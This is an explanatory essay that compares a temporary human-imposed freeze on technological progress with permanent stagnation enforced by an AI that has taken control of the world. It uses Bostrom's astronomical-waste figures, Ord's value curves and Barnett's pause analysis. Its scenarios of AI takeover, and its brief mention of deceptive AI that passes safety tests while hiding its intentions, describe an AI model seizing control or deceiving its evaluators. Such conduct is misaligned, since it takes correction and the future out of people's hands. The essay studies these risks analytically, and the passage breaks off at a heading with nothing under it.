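# What a temporary halt to technological progress would cost compared with a permanent one

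## Two ways progress could stop, and how the loss is counted

Technological progress stops when a society keeps using its existing tools and knowledge but gains no new ones. Such a halt could cause a real loss even if nobody died in it, because much of what people hope for from the future, such as cures for ageing or settlements around other stars, depends on technology that does not exist yet. The size of the loss would depend greatly on whether progress resumed, because a halt of two centuries would delay those things, while a permanent halt would prevent them.

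Nick Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003) is the best-known statement of the worry about postponement. Stars burn whether or not anyone uses their energy, and Bostrom's most cautious estimate is that each second of delay in settling the galaxies around ours loses more than ten trillion possible lives. "Astronomical waste" is the value lost while the resources of the reachable universe go unused. Both kinds of halt described below would add to this waste, the temporary one for a while and the permanent one forever.

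### The two halts

In a human freeze, people choose to stop technological progress. For example, the world's governments might agree to close their research laboratories, license no new machines or drugs, and inspect each other's factories. Farms, hospitals and power stations would run as before, but nobody would build better ones. The agreement would last for decades or centuries, but it would be revisable, meaning that the people living under it could end, shorten or extend it.

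In an AI-enforced stagnation, an AI has taken control of the world and permanently ended progress. It keeps people fed and safe and supplies existing medicine, but blocks any experiment that might lead to something new. Economic growth ends along with science, and no vote or revolt can lift the halt.

Versions of both appear in the physicist Max Tegmark's book *Life 3.0*, which describes twelve ways the arrival of advanced AI might turn out. *AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017) summarises them. In the Gatekeeper scenario, people create a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human) whose goal is to prevent another from being created while interfering as little as possible. Helper robots slightly less intelligent than humans are common, and technological progress never resumes. In the Zookeeper scenario, an all-powerful AI keeps some humans around, and they feel like zoo animals.

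Tegmark also describes scenarios in which humans halt progress. In Reversion, society returns to a pre-technological life in the style of the Amish. In the 1984 scenario, a human-run surveillance state permanently bans certain kinds of AI research. Although humans impose this ban, the people living under it cannot lift it, so it is not a human freeze in the sense used here. It is closer to the Gatekeeper's world in the respect that matters most for this comparison.

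Reversion and 1984 are both meant to stop superintelligence in particular, as are some real proposals. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who regard superintelligence as almost certain doom, want nations to ban advanced AI, the computing infrastructure that supports it and research into better algorithms. A ban with no end date can still be revisable. The treaty they propose would have unlimited duration, but Bostrom (2026) points out in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that they seem to favour building superintelligence eventually, after some very long delay.

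A halt to AI progress alone is narrower than a halt to all technological progress. Vaccines, reactors and rockets could keep improving under a ban like the one Yudkowsky and Soares want, and some of the good future might still arrive, though more slowly. Unless otherwise stated, "halt" from here on means a halt to all technological progress.

### A catastrophe in which nobody dies

The usual definition of existential risk can cover a comfortable, well-fed world as well as an asteroid strike. Bostrom's 2003 paper describes an existential risk as one that threatens either to annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or to curtail its potential permanently and drastically, and the second outcome doesn't require any deaths. *Beyond Existential Risk*, a paper from the research group Forethought, states that human extinction is neither necessary nor sufficient for an existential catastrophe.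 It is not necessary because the world might enter a stable totalitarian regime and never escape. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, gives a reason why it is not sufficient. If other intelligent and sentient beings took over from *Homo sapiens* and flourished, the end of the species need not be a catastrophe from an impartial point of view.

In *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015) imagine a regime that takes over the Earth, makes rebellion impossible and rules for thousands of years, until a supervolcano ruins agriculture and everyone starves. The eruption is bad, but most of the damage was done when escape became impossible, because from then on something was bound to wipe out humanity eventually. By the same reasoning, an AI-enforced stagnation does its damage on the day it becomes impossible to lift, even if life is pleasant for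 millennia afterwards.

The word "permanently" in Bostrom's definition causes a problem, though. In a second example from Cotton-Barratt and Ord, the regime leaves a slight chance of escape. If humanity does escape, the loss was never permanent, so by Bostrom's wording there was no existential catastrophe. But people would have had the same reasons to avoid that regime as to avoid the first one. Cotton-Barratt and Ord therefore propose defining an existential catastrophe as an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value, which is the value of each possible outcome weighted by its probability.

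A halt's exit probability is the chance that it ends with humanity alive and free to develop. Suppose that the future after an exit is worth 100 units, that the future without one is worth almost nothing by comparison, and that humanity would certainly have had the 100 units if the halt had never begun. Greaves describes a dictatorship with about a 1% chance of overthrow. Its exit probability is about 1%, so expected value falls from 100 units to about 1 when the dictatorship takes hold. If overthrow later becomes impossible, the last unit is lost too, and Cotton-Barratt and Ord would count that as a second existential catastrophe.

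A loss counts as an existential catastrophe if it removes a large enough fraction of the future's expected value, and the threshold is partly arbitrary. Greaves suggests 90%, but thinks 50% would be reasonable too. With a 50% threshold and the same toy numbers, a human freeze would be an existential catastrophe if the probability of exiting it were below one half, whatever the people who adopted it intended.

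The probability of escape can be objective or based on the available evidence. Greaves imagines a dictatorship that AI technology has made permanent, a fact known only to the inner circle. A resistance forms, and its members have reasonable hope given what they know. Cotton-Barratt and Ord have objective probabilities in mind, and by that measure the resistance never had a chance. Greaves leans towards probabilities that reflect the available evidence, but would count only what an event causes, not what it reveals. Otherwise the day people learned that the dictatorship was permanent would count as the catastrophe, even though the catastrophe had already happened. People living under an AI could easily be in the resistance's position, so "exit probability" here means the real chance of getting out, which may differ from the inhabitants' own estimate.

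Defining existential risk by expected value also has an odd result. Greaves describes a sadist who creates an astronomical number of tortured people this century and then dies, after which the world returns to normal. The loss might be as great as that from extinction, but it is brief and quite unlike the cases that worry people in practice. Greaves sees a case for excluding it by restoring permanence to the definition. A compromise is enough for comparing halts. An existential risk is a risk of extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential, and a loss still counts as permanent if the chance of reversing it is tiny.

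### Whose wellbeing counts

Two people could agree on every fact about a halt and still disagree about how much is lost, because they disagree about whether to count people who never come to exist.

The survey article *Population Ethics* defines the total view as the view that one outcome is better than another if and only if it contains more total wellbeing. The total is the number of people multiplied by their average quality of life, so a world of 100 people at level 10 is as good as a world of 200 people at level 5. Extra wellbeing counts the same whether it goes to people already alive or to new people. If a halt prevents a billion happy lives, all the wellbeing those lives would have contained is therefore part of the loss.

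On person-affecting views, a halt to progress counts as a loss only if it makes things worse for people who exist or who will exist whether or not it happens. The philosopher Jan Narveson summarized the idea as "We are in favor of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people". If a woman of sixty has a heart disease that the next decade's medicine would have cured, a halt harms her, and that is a loss on either view. If the halt also prevents her remote descendants from existing and settling another star, that adds to the loss only on the total view.

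Very few future people would be born whichever choice is made, so a person-affecting view can include few people beyond those already alive. Bostrom observes that any action with a significant effect on the future changes which sperm fertilises which egg, so different choices lead to different sets of people. A worldwide halt would surely have this effect within a generation. Person-affecting calculations therefore tend to cover only the people alive when the choice is made. In his 2026 paper on superintelligence, Bostrom adopts this perspective and writes simply of the interests of existing people.

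### Value as the area under a curve

To compare a halt that ends with one that does not, it helps to have a single quantity that adds up over time. The philosopher Toby Ord, in *Shaping humanity’s longterm trajectory*, supplies one. Draw a graph with time in years along the bottom, starting from the present, and let the height of the curve, v(t), be the value of humanity's existence per year at time t. The curve stops at τ (the Greek letter tau), when humanity's future ends. The total value of that future, V, is the area under the curve from now until τ. Equivalently, V is the average height multiplied by the duration:

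V = v̄ × τ

where v̄ is the average value per year.

The height measures different things under different theories of value. For a classical utilitarian, v(t) is all the happiness at time t minus all the suffering. Others could include knowledge, art or the natural environment. Ord's two main conditions are that value must be roughly quantitative, so that adding it up makes sense, and that each contribution must belong to a particular time. The total view and some person-affecting views easily meet these conditions. A view that ranks futures by the average wellbeing of everybody who ever lives fails, because that average cannot be calculated one year at a time.

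Ord also gives a year of happiness the same weight whenever it occurs. Economists often discount later benefits, partly because people may prefer good things sooner. But Ord cites evidence that people are roughly indifferent to timing when the benefits go to others, and he accepts the moral case for treating people equally whenever they live. Humanity may not survive to enjoy a later benefit, which is a good reason for caution about the far future, but Ord accounts for that risk separately, through the probabilities of different curves.

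If a year now is worth v₀, the next century is worth roughly 100 × v₀. The whole future is worth (v̄ / v₀) × (τ / 100) times as much, where v̄ is the average value of a year and τ is the number of years the future lasts. If humanity lasts as long as a typical species, about a million years, τ / 100 is 10,000. The Earth should stay habitable for roughly a billion years, and Ord thinks that descendants who moved to other stars could last at least a thousand times as long as that.

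Three curves will do for the comparison of halts.

With uninterrupted progress, the curve starts at v₀, climbs as technology improves, and then stays on a high plateau until τ. The area under it is v̄ × τ. No one knows the real shape, and Ord's own illustration has two peaks and a decline, but a plateau keeps the comparison simple.

During a temporary human freeze, the curve stays flat at v₀, and afterwards it makes the same climb it would have made without the freeze. Ord treats delays this way, shifting the whole future to the right and filling the gap with a flat line. The lost area under the curve is the delay cost, and its size depends on whether the freeze also delays the end of humanity. If something outside human control fixes τ, such as the death of a star, a 200-year freeze replaces 200 years on the plateau with 200 years at today's level. If humanity would have ended itself, for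 instance with a dangerous invention, the end may also come 200 years later, and then no plateau years are lost. Assuming a fixed end makes the loss from a freeze larger, so it is the safer assumption to start from.

With AI-enforced stagnation, the line stays flat at v₀ until τ. The area under it is v₀ × τ, and the permanent loss is (v̄ − v₀) × τ, again assuming τ stays the same.

The area under that last curve is greater than zero. When Ord compares existential catastrophes with other changes, he treats the value left after a catastrophe as zero. He justifies this simplification by noting that an event counts as an existential catastrophe only if it leaves at most about a tenth of V. If humanity lasts equally long either way, a flat line leaves the fraction v₀ / v̄. Stagnation is then an existential catastrophe by Ord's standard only if an average year of the uninterrupted future would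 be worth at least ten times a year now. Anyone who expects a large interstellar civilisation and holds the total view will think the ratio is far higher than ten. Assuming equal duration also overstates the value left under stagnation, since people who never leave the Earth cannot outlast it.

### The reference case

The second and third curves begin with the same flat line only if life under the two halts is equally good. Nothing guarantees this, so the reference case for everything that follows assumes that population, comfort and freedom in daily life are the same under a human freeze and under AI-enforced stagnation. People eat equally well, live equally long, and travel and speak as they please. The only difference is that the people living under the freeze can end it, whereas the stagnation is permanent.

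Without this assumption the comparison would mix several things together. Set the Zookeeper's world beside a comfortable, voluntary freeze and it looks far worse, but part of the difference comes from the misery of the inhabitants, and one could not say how much of it came from their never getting out. Or set the Gatekeeper's world, with its helpful robots, beside Reversion. Now the AI's world is probably the better place to live in any given year, for reasons that have nothing to do with who can lift the halt. Once daily life is equal, the two curves coincide until the day the freeze lifts, and the whole difference in area lies after that day. (It still has two sources, since the freeze is both shorter than the stagnation and open to revision, and these can come apart.)

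The reference case is somewhat less realistic because it sets aside differences in daily life between the two halts. A worldwide freeze might need intrusive policing, and an AI might keep the peace better than governments do, or treat people much worse. The two halts could also differ in background risk, the yearly chance of catastrophe from causes other than the technology being held back, such as an asteroid or a war fought with existing weapons. The reference case does not specify whether this risk is equal.

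It also leaves open what self-government is worth for its own sake. "Freedom in daily life" covers work, speech and movement, but it cannot cover the power to lift the halt, because that power is what differs between the two cases. Someone might reasonably hold that a people under an AI's permanent control loses something every year, even if their daily lives are the same as they would have been under a freeze. If what they lose is a good with an amount and a date, Ord's method can include it by lowering the curve, but if it is a right, no area on the graph represents it. Ord accepts that the method measures only how much value is at stake, and that personal freedoms or unbreakable rules that do not reduce to value need a separate argument.

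## The view that delay costs almost nothing beside permanent loss

The height and duration of the uninterrupted future's plateau mainly determine how much more we would lose from a permanent halt than from a temporary one. Bostrom roughly estimated the height in 2003. He used the estimate first to show that an enormous number of lives are lost to delay, and then to argue that people who care about those lives should worry much more about whether the good future arrives than about when.

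### From stars to lives

The calculation covers the Virgo Supercluster, a group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way and that Bostrom takes to contain about 10¹³ (ten trillion) stars. He supposes that an advanced civilisation could build a planet-sized computer at each star and run it on the star's energy. One estimate he cites puts the output of such a machine at 10⁴² operations per second. Across the supercluster that makes

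10¹³ stars × 10⁴² operations per second = 10⁵⁵ operations per second.

A human brain, on the estimates Bostrom uses, performs about 10¹⁷ operations per second or fewer. If running the same operations on a computer produces the same experiences, the supercluster could support

10⁵⁵ ÷ 10¹⁷ = 10³⁸ minds at once,

and Bostrom thinks that simulating realistic surroundings for them would need little extra computing. Suppose each mind lives for about a century. Then every century of delay costs about 10³⁸ lives. A century contains roughly three billion seconds, which gives Bostrom's figure of about 10²⁹ lives per second.

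Some readers will doubt that a computer could have experiences at all, so Bostrom repeats the calculation with biological humans. He assumes an average star could sustain about 10¹⁰ of them, a little more than the Earth's present population. The supercluster could then hold 10²³ people at a time. If they too live for a century each, a century of delay means 10²³ fewer lives, or a little over 10¹³ per second, which is the source of the ten trillion figure mentioned earlier.

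A third, much higher estimate comes from the astronomer Milan Ćirković, who had used the rate at which entropy increases to put the loss at 10⁴⁶ or more lives per century. Bostrom sets this figure aside because it assumes that a civilisation could use all of the lost entropy, and no known technology comes close to that. The highest and lowest estimates differ by 23 powers of ten, which doesn't trouble Bostrom because his argument depends only on the numbers being huge.

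Settling a supercluster would take millions of years even at the speed of light, so nobody could fill it with people in the first century after a freeze. If the end date is fixed, the century lost to a delay is the last one, when every star would already be in use.

Taken alone, this seems to favor haste. Bostrom remarks that few other philanthropic causes could match the payoff from bringing settlement forward by a single second. If people froze technological progress for a century, they would delay settlement by three billion seconds, which would seem to be among the worst choices they could make.

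### A huge number and a small fraction

The argument for haste leaves out the chance of losing the future altogether. Someone deciding whether to accept a delay has to compare the loss from the delay with that chance, and both losses consist of the same lives. If the supercluster turned out to have ten times as many stars, a century's delay would mean ten times as many lives lost, but so would a permanent halt, and the ratio between the two would not change. For the same reason, the 23 orders of magnitude between the estimates don't affect the comparison.

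What remains is a ratio of times. Galaxies last for billions of years, while the delays that people could realistically cause or prevent, Bostrom writes, last for years or decades. (A freeze of several centuries is longer than he had in mind, but still tiny on this scale.) Say that the resources stay usable for T years. A delay of D years then wastes the fraction D / T of the future's value. Reducing existential risk by one percentage point adds one hundredth of that value in expectation. The two balance when

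D / T = 0.01, or D = 0.01 × T.

If the future lasts one billion years, cutting existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of ten million years. Galaxies last for several billion years, so Bostrom can put the figure at "over 10 million years".

The same figures show how little of that value would survive an AI-enforced stagnation. Suppose the AI keeps ten billion people alive on the Earth for the billion years or so that the planet stays habitable. If they live for a century each, that makes 10¹⁷ lives, which is an astronomical number in its own right. But a supercluster full of biological humans would hold 10³⁰ lives over the same period, so stagnation keeps about one part in ten trillion. On the total view it is hardly better than extinction. (A century's delay, at 10²³ lives, costs a million times as many lives as the stagnation would ever contain. Absolute numbers are a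 poor guide here.)

Bostrom concludes that utilitarians should make reducing existential risk their "priority number one, two, three and four", advice that the Forethought paper *Beyond Existential Risk* examines. The paper describes its intended audience as risk-neutral, which matters because the comparison above treats a one-in-a-hundred chance of saving the future as worth exactly a hundredth of the future. Bostrom limits his conclusion to people who want the greatest total wellbeing, and accepts that anyone concerned mainly with people alive now would have to give speed more weight.

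### How much slips away each year

"Billions of years" is a loose figure to rest a comparison on. Two later estimates put a number on the yearly loss.

Paul Christiano (2013), in a blog post also titled *Astronomical waste*, argued that because the universe has existed for more than ten billion years, one should not expect natural processes to destroy more than about one part in ten billion of its accessible value in a year. A process that halved that value every thousand years, for instance, would have left practically nothing by now. The argument gives only a rough upper limit on the loss to expect before examining the processes themselves, and it does not cover a destructive process that began recently.

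Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, looked at one process in particular, the expansion of space. Distant galaxies are receding from ours, and the expansion is speeding up. Beyond a certain distance, even a beam of light that left the Earth today would never arrive. That distance is currently about 16.5 billion light years, and the sphere inside it contains some 20 billion galaxies. Its radius shrinks by about one light year every year. Because volume depends on the cube of the radius, the proportional loss of volume is three times the proportional loss of radius:

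3 × (1 / 16.5 billion) ≈ 1 / 5.5 billion.

Ord estimates that about one part in five billion of the reachable universe passes out of reach each year. That is about three galaxies a year, or thousands of stars every second.

Ord's rate is twice Christiano's upper limit, but the two are close for estimates with such different foundations. Losing 1% of the reachable galaxies would take about 50 million years at Ord's rate and at least 100 million at Christiano's. Bostrom's figure of ten million years is conservative by comparison.

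The proportion also changes little under different assumptions about technology. A civilisation whose ships travel at a tenth of the speed of light could reach only a thousandth as much matter as one travelling at nearly light speed, but a year's delay would still put roughly the same share of that matter out of reach. Ord finds similar results for any speed between 2% and 100% of the speed of light. Below about 0.2%, a civilisation might never leave the Milky Way, and then it would lose almost nothing to the expansion of space.

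Bostrom's paper opens with suns heating and lighting empty rooms. This wasted sunlight may be the smaller part of the loss. Stars will radiate less than 0.1% of their mass as light, whereas matter falling into a black hole can release 5.7% of its mass that way. Ord suggests that a civilisation able to exploit this process, or a similar one, would find the starlight wasted before its arrival insignificant. Nobody knows whether this could be done in practice.

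Waiting might even allow more computation. Erasing a bit takes less energy at a lower temperature, and the universe is cooling, so a civilisation that wanted to compute as much as possible might gather its matter and then leave its machines off for hundreds of billions of years. Other researchers have questioned the idea, and Ord warns that hardware may not work reliably in such cold. If the idea is right, though, most of Bostrom's 10³⁸ simulated minds would live in the very distant future whatever happened now, and a freeze of a few centuries would deprive them of little beyond the galaxies that had moved out of reach in the meantime.

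Ord's rate depends on dark energy, the unknown cause of the universe's accelerating expansion, staying constant. Current measurements fit that assumption to within about 10%, but they don't rule out alternatives. If the expansion stopped accelerating, there would be no fixed limit on how many galaxies a civilisation could reach, and delay would sacrifice less. If dark energy grew stronger over time, space might eventually tear apart galaxies, planets and atoms, so a civilisation would have limited time and less reason to be patient.

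### Freezes of different lengths

The table is based on Ord's rate of one part in five billion a year and on two assumptions. The first is that a freeze on human technological progress delays the first departures by exactly as long as the freeze lasts. The second is that losing a given share of the galaxies means losing the same share of the future's value.

| Halt | Galaxies that pass out of reach | Share of the future's value lost |
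|---|---|---|
| Human freeze, 50 years | about 150 | 0.00000001 (1 × 10⁻⁸) |
| Human freeze, 100 years | about 300 | 0.00000002 (2 × 10⁻⁸) |
| Human freeze, 300 years | about 900 | 0.00000006 (6 × 10⁻⁸) |
| Human freeze, 1,000 years | about 3,000 | 0.0000002 (2 × 10⁻⁷) |
| AI-enforced stagnation | all of them, about 20 billion | nearly 1 |

(Ord rounds both the rate and the number of galaxies, so the middle column matches the last only approximately.)

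By this measure, the loss from stagnation is about fifty million times the loss from a 100-year freeze and five million times the loss from a 1,000-year freeze. The differences among the freezes are trivial by comparison. If a government let a planned 100-year freeze run to 300 years, the loss from delay would triple but still be less than a ten-millionth of the loss from stagnation.

Only an extremely long halt would lose a large share of the reachable galaxies. Waiting a million years loses about 0.02% of them, and waiting 100 million loses about 2%. A delay of a billion years would lose about a fifth, and ten billion years about four fifths. A halt that was certain to end would have to last well over a billion years to reach Greaves's 50% threshold for an existential catastrophe through lost galaxies alone. Earth would no longer be habitable by then, so people who stayed there could not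 survive a halt that long.

Let p be the chance that the good future arrives without a freeze, and suppose that a 100-year freeze raises this chance by r. The expected value is p × V without the freeze and (p + r) × (1 − 0.00000002) × V with it, so the freeze has the higher expected value when r is more than about 0.00000002 × p. If the good future was almost certain anyway, the freeze would need to cut the chance of permanent loss by about two in a hundred million, which is a little less than the chance of tossing 25 heads in a row. If the good future had only an even chance, about one in a hundred million would be enough, because the delay loses nothing in the cases where there was no good future to delay.

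Ord points out that a year's delay would also be worthwhile for benefits other than safety, such as making ships faster by one part in five billion or improving what the civilisation achieved in each galaxy by the same proportion. In *The precipice* (2020), he rejects the idea that the receding galaxies call for a grand strategy of haste. He writes of the yearly loss, "It is this relative reduction in our potential that matters."

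This doesn't make a freeze a good idea. The r in the calculation is a net figure, so any new danger that a freeze creates counts against the danger it removes. If a 100-year freeze raised the chance of permanent loss by even one in a million, that increase would do fifty times as much harm as the delay itself. No one can estimate existential risk to eight decimal places, so the harm from delay is much smaller than the uncertainty about risk. The case for or against a freeze therefore depends almost entirely on whether it makes a permanent loss more or less likely. Bostrom's claim that "even the slightest effect" on the chance of eventual settlement outweighs any effect on its timing is slightly too strong, since for every length of delay there is some effect too small to outweigh it. But even for a freeze lasting centuries, the smallest change in risk that would outweigh the delay is far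 too small to measure.

### What happens to the end of the future

The table includes only the galaxies that move out of reach. If humanity's end date is fixed, a freeze also shortens humanity's time on the plateau. Ord gives a simple formula for that loss, which he derives for an advance in progress, and notes that a delay is the same thing in reverse.

Let δt be the length of the freeze, in years. The freeze adds a flat slice at today's level, worth v₀ × δt. With a fixed end date it also removes the last δt years of the original future, worth about v(τ) × δt, where v(τ) is the value of a year at the very end. So

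delay cost ≈ (v(τ) − v₀) × δt.

The formula is accurate as long as the height of the curve changes little over the final δt years, as it does on a plateau. With Bostrom's biological figures, v(τ) corresponds to 10²³ people and v₀ to about 10¹⁰, so subtracting v₀ makes almost no difference. His figure for lives lost per second is in effect v(τ) converted into lives. If humanity's last centuries were going to be worse than the present one, v(τ) would be lower than v₀, and a freeze would improve the future by replacing those bad years with years like the present.

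If the end date moves with progress instead, the freeze removes nothing from the end, so the delay produces a net gain of v₀ × δt, the value of the added slice.

In Forethought's *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024), Ord likens an advance in progress under these conditions to skipping a good early track on an album that keeps improving. The listener gets to the best songs sooner but hears one fewer good song. In this analogy, a freeze adds an extra track. Ord's examples of endings with a fixed date are the burning out of the sun, an asteroid strike and a supervolcanic eruption. His examples of endings that move with progress are nuclear war, the early exhaustion of resources and the slow build-up of bureaucracy or decadence. He does not try to settle which kind is more likely.

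The last of these examples fits a human freeze badly, because Ord imagines everything shifting at once, including institutions and culture, whereas a freeze stops only technology. Bureaucracy could keep accumulating during the freeze. If bureaucracy is what finally brings civilisation down, the collapse might come on the same date as it would have without the freeze, or even before the freeze ended.

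Space keeps expanding even if the end date moves. If humanity is going to settle billions of galaxies, a century's freeze puts about 300 of them out of reach, and their value would far exceed that of one more century on Earth. The gain of v₀ × δt is decisive only if humanity was never going to spread that far. A freeze would be a modest improvement for a civilisation that would have stayed on one planet until one of its own inventions destroyed it.

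With a fixed end date, the formula shows most plainly why the two halts come apart. It contains the value of a year at the end but not the number of years before it. A century's freeze costs the same amount whether humanity would have lasted a million years or a billion, provided that the plateau is equally high. The permanent loss from stagnation, (v̄ − v₀) × τ, grows with every additional year. On a level plateau v(τ) is nearly the same as v̄, and the second loss divided by the first is roughly

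τ / δt.

If the future lasts a billion years and the freeze lasts a hundred, this ratio is ten million. That is smaller than the ratio in the table because losing a century removes one part in ten million of a billion-year future, about five times as much as the lost galaxies do. If the future lasts for trillions of years, as Ord thinks possible for people who migrate to other stars, the missing century matters much less and the lost galaxies account for nearly all of the loss from delay.

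Permanent loss outweighs delay by less if humanity has a short future. If civilisation were certain to last only as long as a typical species, about a million years, a 100-year freeze would lose one part in ten thousand of the future's value, and avoiding a percentage point of existential risk would justify a delay of 10,000 years. That is still a long time, but it is a thousandth of Bostrom's figure. Doubt about whether humanity will last longer has a weaker effect. Even a one-in-ten chance of lasting a billion years makes the expected duration at least 100 million years, so a century's delay with a fixed end date would lose about one part in a million of the expected value.

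The way value grows over time could overturn this comparison. If value grew by 1% a year right up to a fixed end date, most of the total would lie in the last few centuries, and a 100-year freeze would lose about 63% of it. Ord acknowledges that advancing progress can compete with reducing existential risk when value increases exponentially until the end, but thinks this unlikely over the very long run. Growth of 1% a year for 10,000 years would multiply value by about 10⁴³, and a civilisation with a finite number of stars would need to keep drawing more value from the same matter, so a plateau seems more likely.

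### Four assumptions

The argument so far depends on four assumptions about value. Bostrom states the first and last fairly openly, and thinks his conclusion could still hold if both were relaxed somewhat.

1. Value is linear in resources. Two galaxies of equal size, equally well used, are worth exactly twice as much as one. The table needs this in order to treat a share of the galaxies as a share of the value.

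2. People are replaceable. If everyone now alive died painlessly and an equally happy population immediately took their place and carried on their work, nothing of moral importance would have been lost. The people who die during a freeze therefore affect the result only through the total amount of wellbeing.

3. Values do not change during the delay. The civilisation that sets out for the stars after a freeze is as good, by the standards of people today, as the one that would have set out without it. Bostrom's ten million years of delay requires this to hold over a period more than thirty times as long as *Homo sapiens* has existed.

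4. There is no time discounting, which Ord's method also leaves out.

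## The view that a temporary freeze may turn into a permanent one

The estimates so far of the loss from a human freeze apply only if the freeze ends. If people never lifted it, the loss would match that of an AI-enforced stagnation, even though they had kept the power to restart progress. Even a small chance of this would account for most of the expected loss. A 100-year freeze would lose about two parts in a hundred million of the future's value through lost galaxies, so a one-in-a-thousand chance that it never ends would carry an expected loss 50,000 times as large as the loss from the delay.

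Most writing on how a temporary halt could become permanent is about pausing AI development alone. Only some of it applies to a freeze on all technology.

### Barnett's case

In 2023 the researcher Matthew Barnett put the chance of an indefinite AI pause at between 10% and 50%. By this he meant legal restrictions, with no fixed or predictable end date, that hold back the spread of advanced AI for more than ten years compared with a world that left developers alone. He defined advanced AI as systems that could do nearly all human intellectual work at a running cost of less than $25 an hour. A ban that held for fifteen years and then collapsed would count if nobody could have predicted the collapse, so the estimate is not the chance of a permanent halt. Barnett discusses that possibility separately and does not find it particularly plausible.

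He describes three routes to an indefinite pause. Governments might pass an open-ended ban because they feared AI as they now fear human cloning. They might adopt a short pause and keep extending it. Or they might regulate AI so strictly that nobody could build it, even without a ban. His example of the third route is American nuclear power. Companies may legally build reactors, but capacity has barely grown since 1990, in part because regulators could keep adding requirements.

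Barnett expects governments to extend a temporary pause by default, mainly because they would require a company to prove that its new system is safe before lifting it. Many people who worry about AI fear a system that hides its intentions even under close examination. Good behaviour in tests would not prove that a system is safe, because a deceptive one would behave well too. Without an incredible breakthrough in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside an AI, Barnett thinks no company could meet this standard in six months, and he doubts that any could in decades or perhaps even centuries. A government that kept demanding such proof could therefore make the pause permanent without intending to.

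Waiting could also make the restart more frightening. During a pause in AI development, chips may keep getting cheaper and more plentiful, so the first developers to resume could train much larger systems than anyone had before. Capabilities might then jump almost overnight. A longer pause would make the jump larger, and a government that foresees this may prefer to extend the pause again. A freeze on all technological progress would weaken this effect because chips would stop improving, though factories could still make more of the existing ones.

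Barnett also concludes, with some hesitation, that a pause of more than a few decades would plausibly require a worldwide police state, because training AI would keep getting cheaper. He thought it should eventually be possible to train human-level AI with about 10²⁴ operations, which cost around $1 million in 2023. The price of computation had halved every two or three years since 1945. If an international ban made chips eleven times as expensive, hardware progress at the old rate would cancel the increase in about a decade, and better algorithms would cut the cost further. To maintain the pause, governments would have to monitor ever smaller computers and stop people from sharing ideas. If the police state were stable enough, its subjects might come over the centuries to see a world without progress as natural and desirable, and the pause would last until an unrelated catastrophe killed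 them all.

A police state could do lasting damage even if it ended on schedule. Barnett points to East Germany, where decades of communist rule still affected how people voted more than thirty years after reunification. This casts doubt on the assumption that values do not change during a delay. A freeze might last only as long as its founders intended and still leave society more distrustful than when it began.

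Barnett gives examples of both temporary and lasting halts. Biologists voluntarily halted some recombinant DNA research in 1974 and later resumed it, and two American moratoria, a partial one on genetic screening in 2013 and one on making pathogens more dangerous in 2014, also ended. But a 1958 moratorium on above-ground nuclear tests led to the treaty of 1963, and the bans on human cloning and on editing heritable genes have no end in sight. Germany stopped some of its nuclear reactors for three months after the Fukushima accident in 2011, and the moratorium became part of a plan to close them all. Three of these seven halts ended and four hardened into longer restrictions. Even if they were a random sample, the result would be consistent with anything from about 18% to 90% of moratoria hardening, and Barnett picked his cases as illustrations. They show that a government can sincerely promise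 a three-month halt that ends up lasting much longer, but not that a halt will last forever, because the oldest is less than seventy years old and governments could still reverse every one of them.

### "Not today"

Bostrom's list of ways an AI pause could go wrong includes a brief moratorium that "calcifies into a de facto permaban", or that governments keep extending without ever making it permanent. He offers two explanations of how a halt could continue indefinitely without anyone having chosen that.

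One is ordinary procrastination. Bostrom imagines a person who has resolved to swim but balks at the cold water. To explain this with a constant discount rate, one would need a rate of around 50% per minute, which would be absurd in any other setting. Hyperbolic discounting fits better: people care a great deal about the difference between now and soon, and very little about the same difference between two distant dates. In a common version of the formula, a benefit or cost of size X that lies D years away feels like

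X / (1 + kD),

where k measures impatience.

Suppose that lifting a halt would bring 10 units of fear and disruption at once and 15 units of benefit five years later, and let k be 0.2. Thirty years before the deadline, the harm feels like 10 / 7, or about 1.4, and the benefit like 15 / 8, or about 1.9, so people sincerely agree to lift the halt at the deadline. On the day itself, the harm feels like 10 and the benefit like 15 / 2, or 7.5, so they put it off for another thirty years. The new plan looks as attractive as the old one did, and it will fail in the same way. This reversal could not happen with a constant discount rate, because the ratio of harm to benefit would stay the same however far away the deadline was.

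The other explanation works even if everybody is consistent. If the people in charge are always middle-aged and healthy, they would rather wait thirty years, because they expect to be alive at the end and the wait makes the technology safer. Thirty years later they are old and want the halt lifted, but a new middle-aged group has taken over and would rather wait another thirty years for the same reasons. Bostrom thinks competition among many actors would probably prevent such endless postponement. He is more concerned about a single dominant actor, or an international body with wide discretion over timing.

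Many such groups would oversee a freeze lasting centuries, and after the first few, no one in office would remember what technological progress was like. But in every generation the old and the sick would have strong reasons to campaign against the freeze, and in an ageing democracy they might win. Bostrom's explanation works only if they have little influence over the decision.

### Pauses that end by themselves

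A pause is easiest to end when it lapses unless somebody renews it. Bostrom compares three arrangements that differ greatly in this respect.

If the leading AI developer pauses to take extra precautions, its pause ends when a competitor catches up. The competitor might agree to pause too, but as more companies reached the same level, one of them would eventually resume development. Bostrom finds this type of pause relatively attractive, partly because it is less likely to become permanent. It would also be short, because he estimates that the current leader, whoever it is, is only a few months ahead.

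A government moratorium can last much longer than any company's lead, so it can also outlast its usefulness. Bostrom thinks this danger depends on how the moratorium came about. Officials who adopted it as a technical precaution could drop it fairly easily. If it grew out of a political movement that had stigmatised the idea of superintelligence, a politician would take a serious risk by proposing to lift it. The moratorium would still face pressure from abroad, because voters and generals could see what other countries were gaining.

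A tightly enforced worldwide ban would remove even that pressure, because development could not continue anywhere. Bostrom warns that such a ban could become permanent. Under looser enforcement, development would continue in the least cooperative states or in secret programmes. In an extreme case, the ban might hold until dangerous models could run on ordinary consumer hardware, and the halt would then end with nobody able to govern them.

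The human freeze is much more like the worldwide ban than like the other two. It would have to cover every country, since a single country that kept inventing would break it. If it worked, people would have no example of continued progress to compare themselves with, and the longer they waited, the harder it would be to see what they were losing. A shorter international pause would not have to work this way. Bostrom suggests that the United States and China might suspend large training runs for a fixed period, perhaps with inspectors checking that their biggest data centres were idle, and then resume.

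### Reasons to expect an exit

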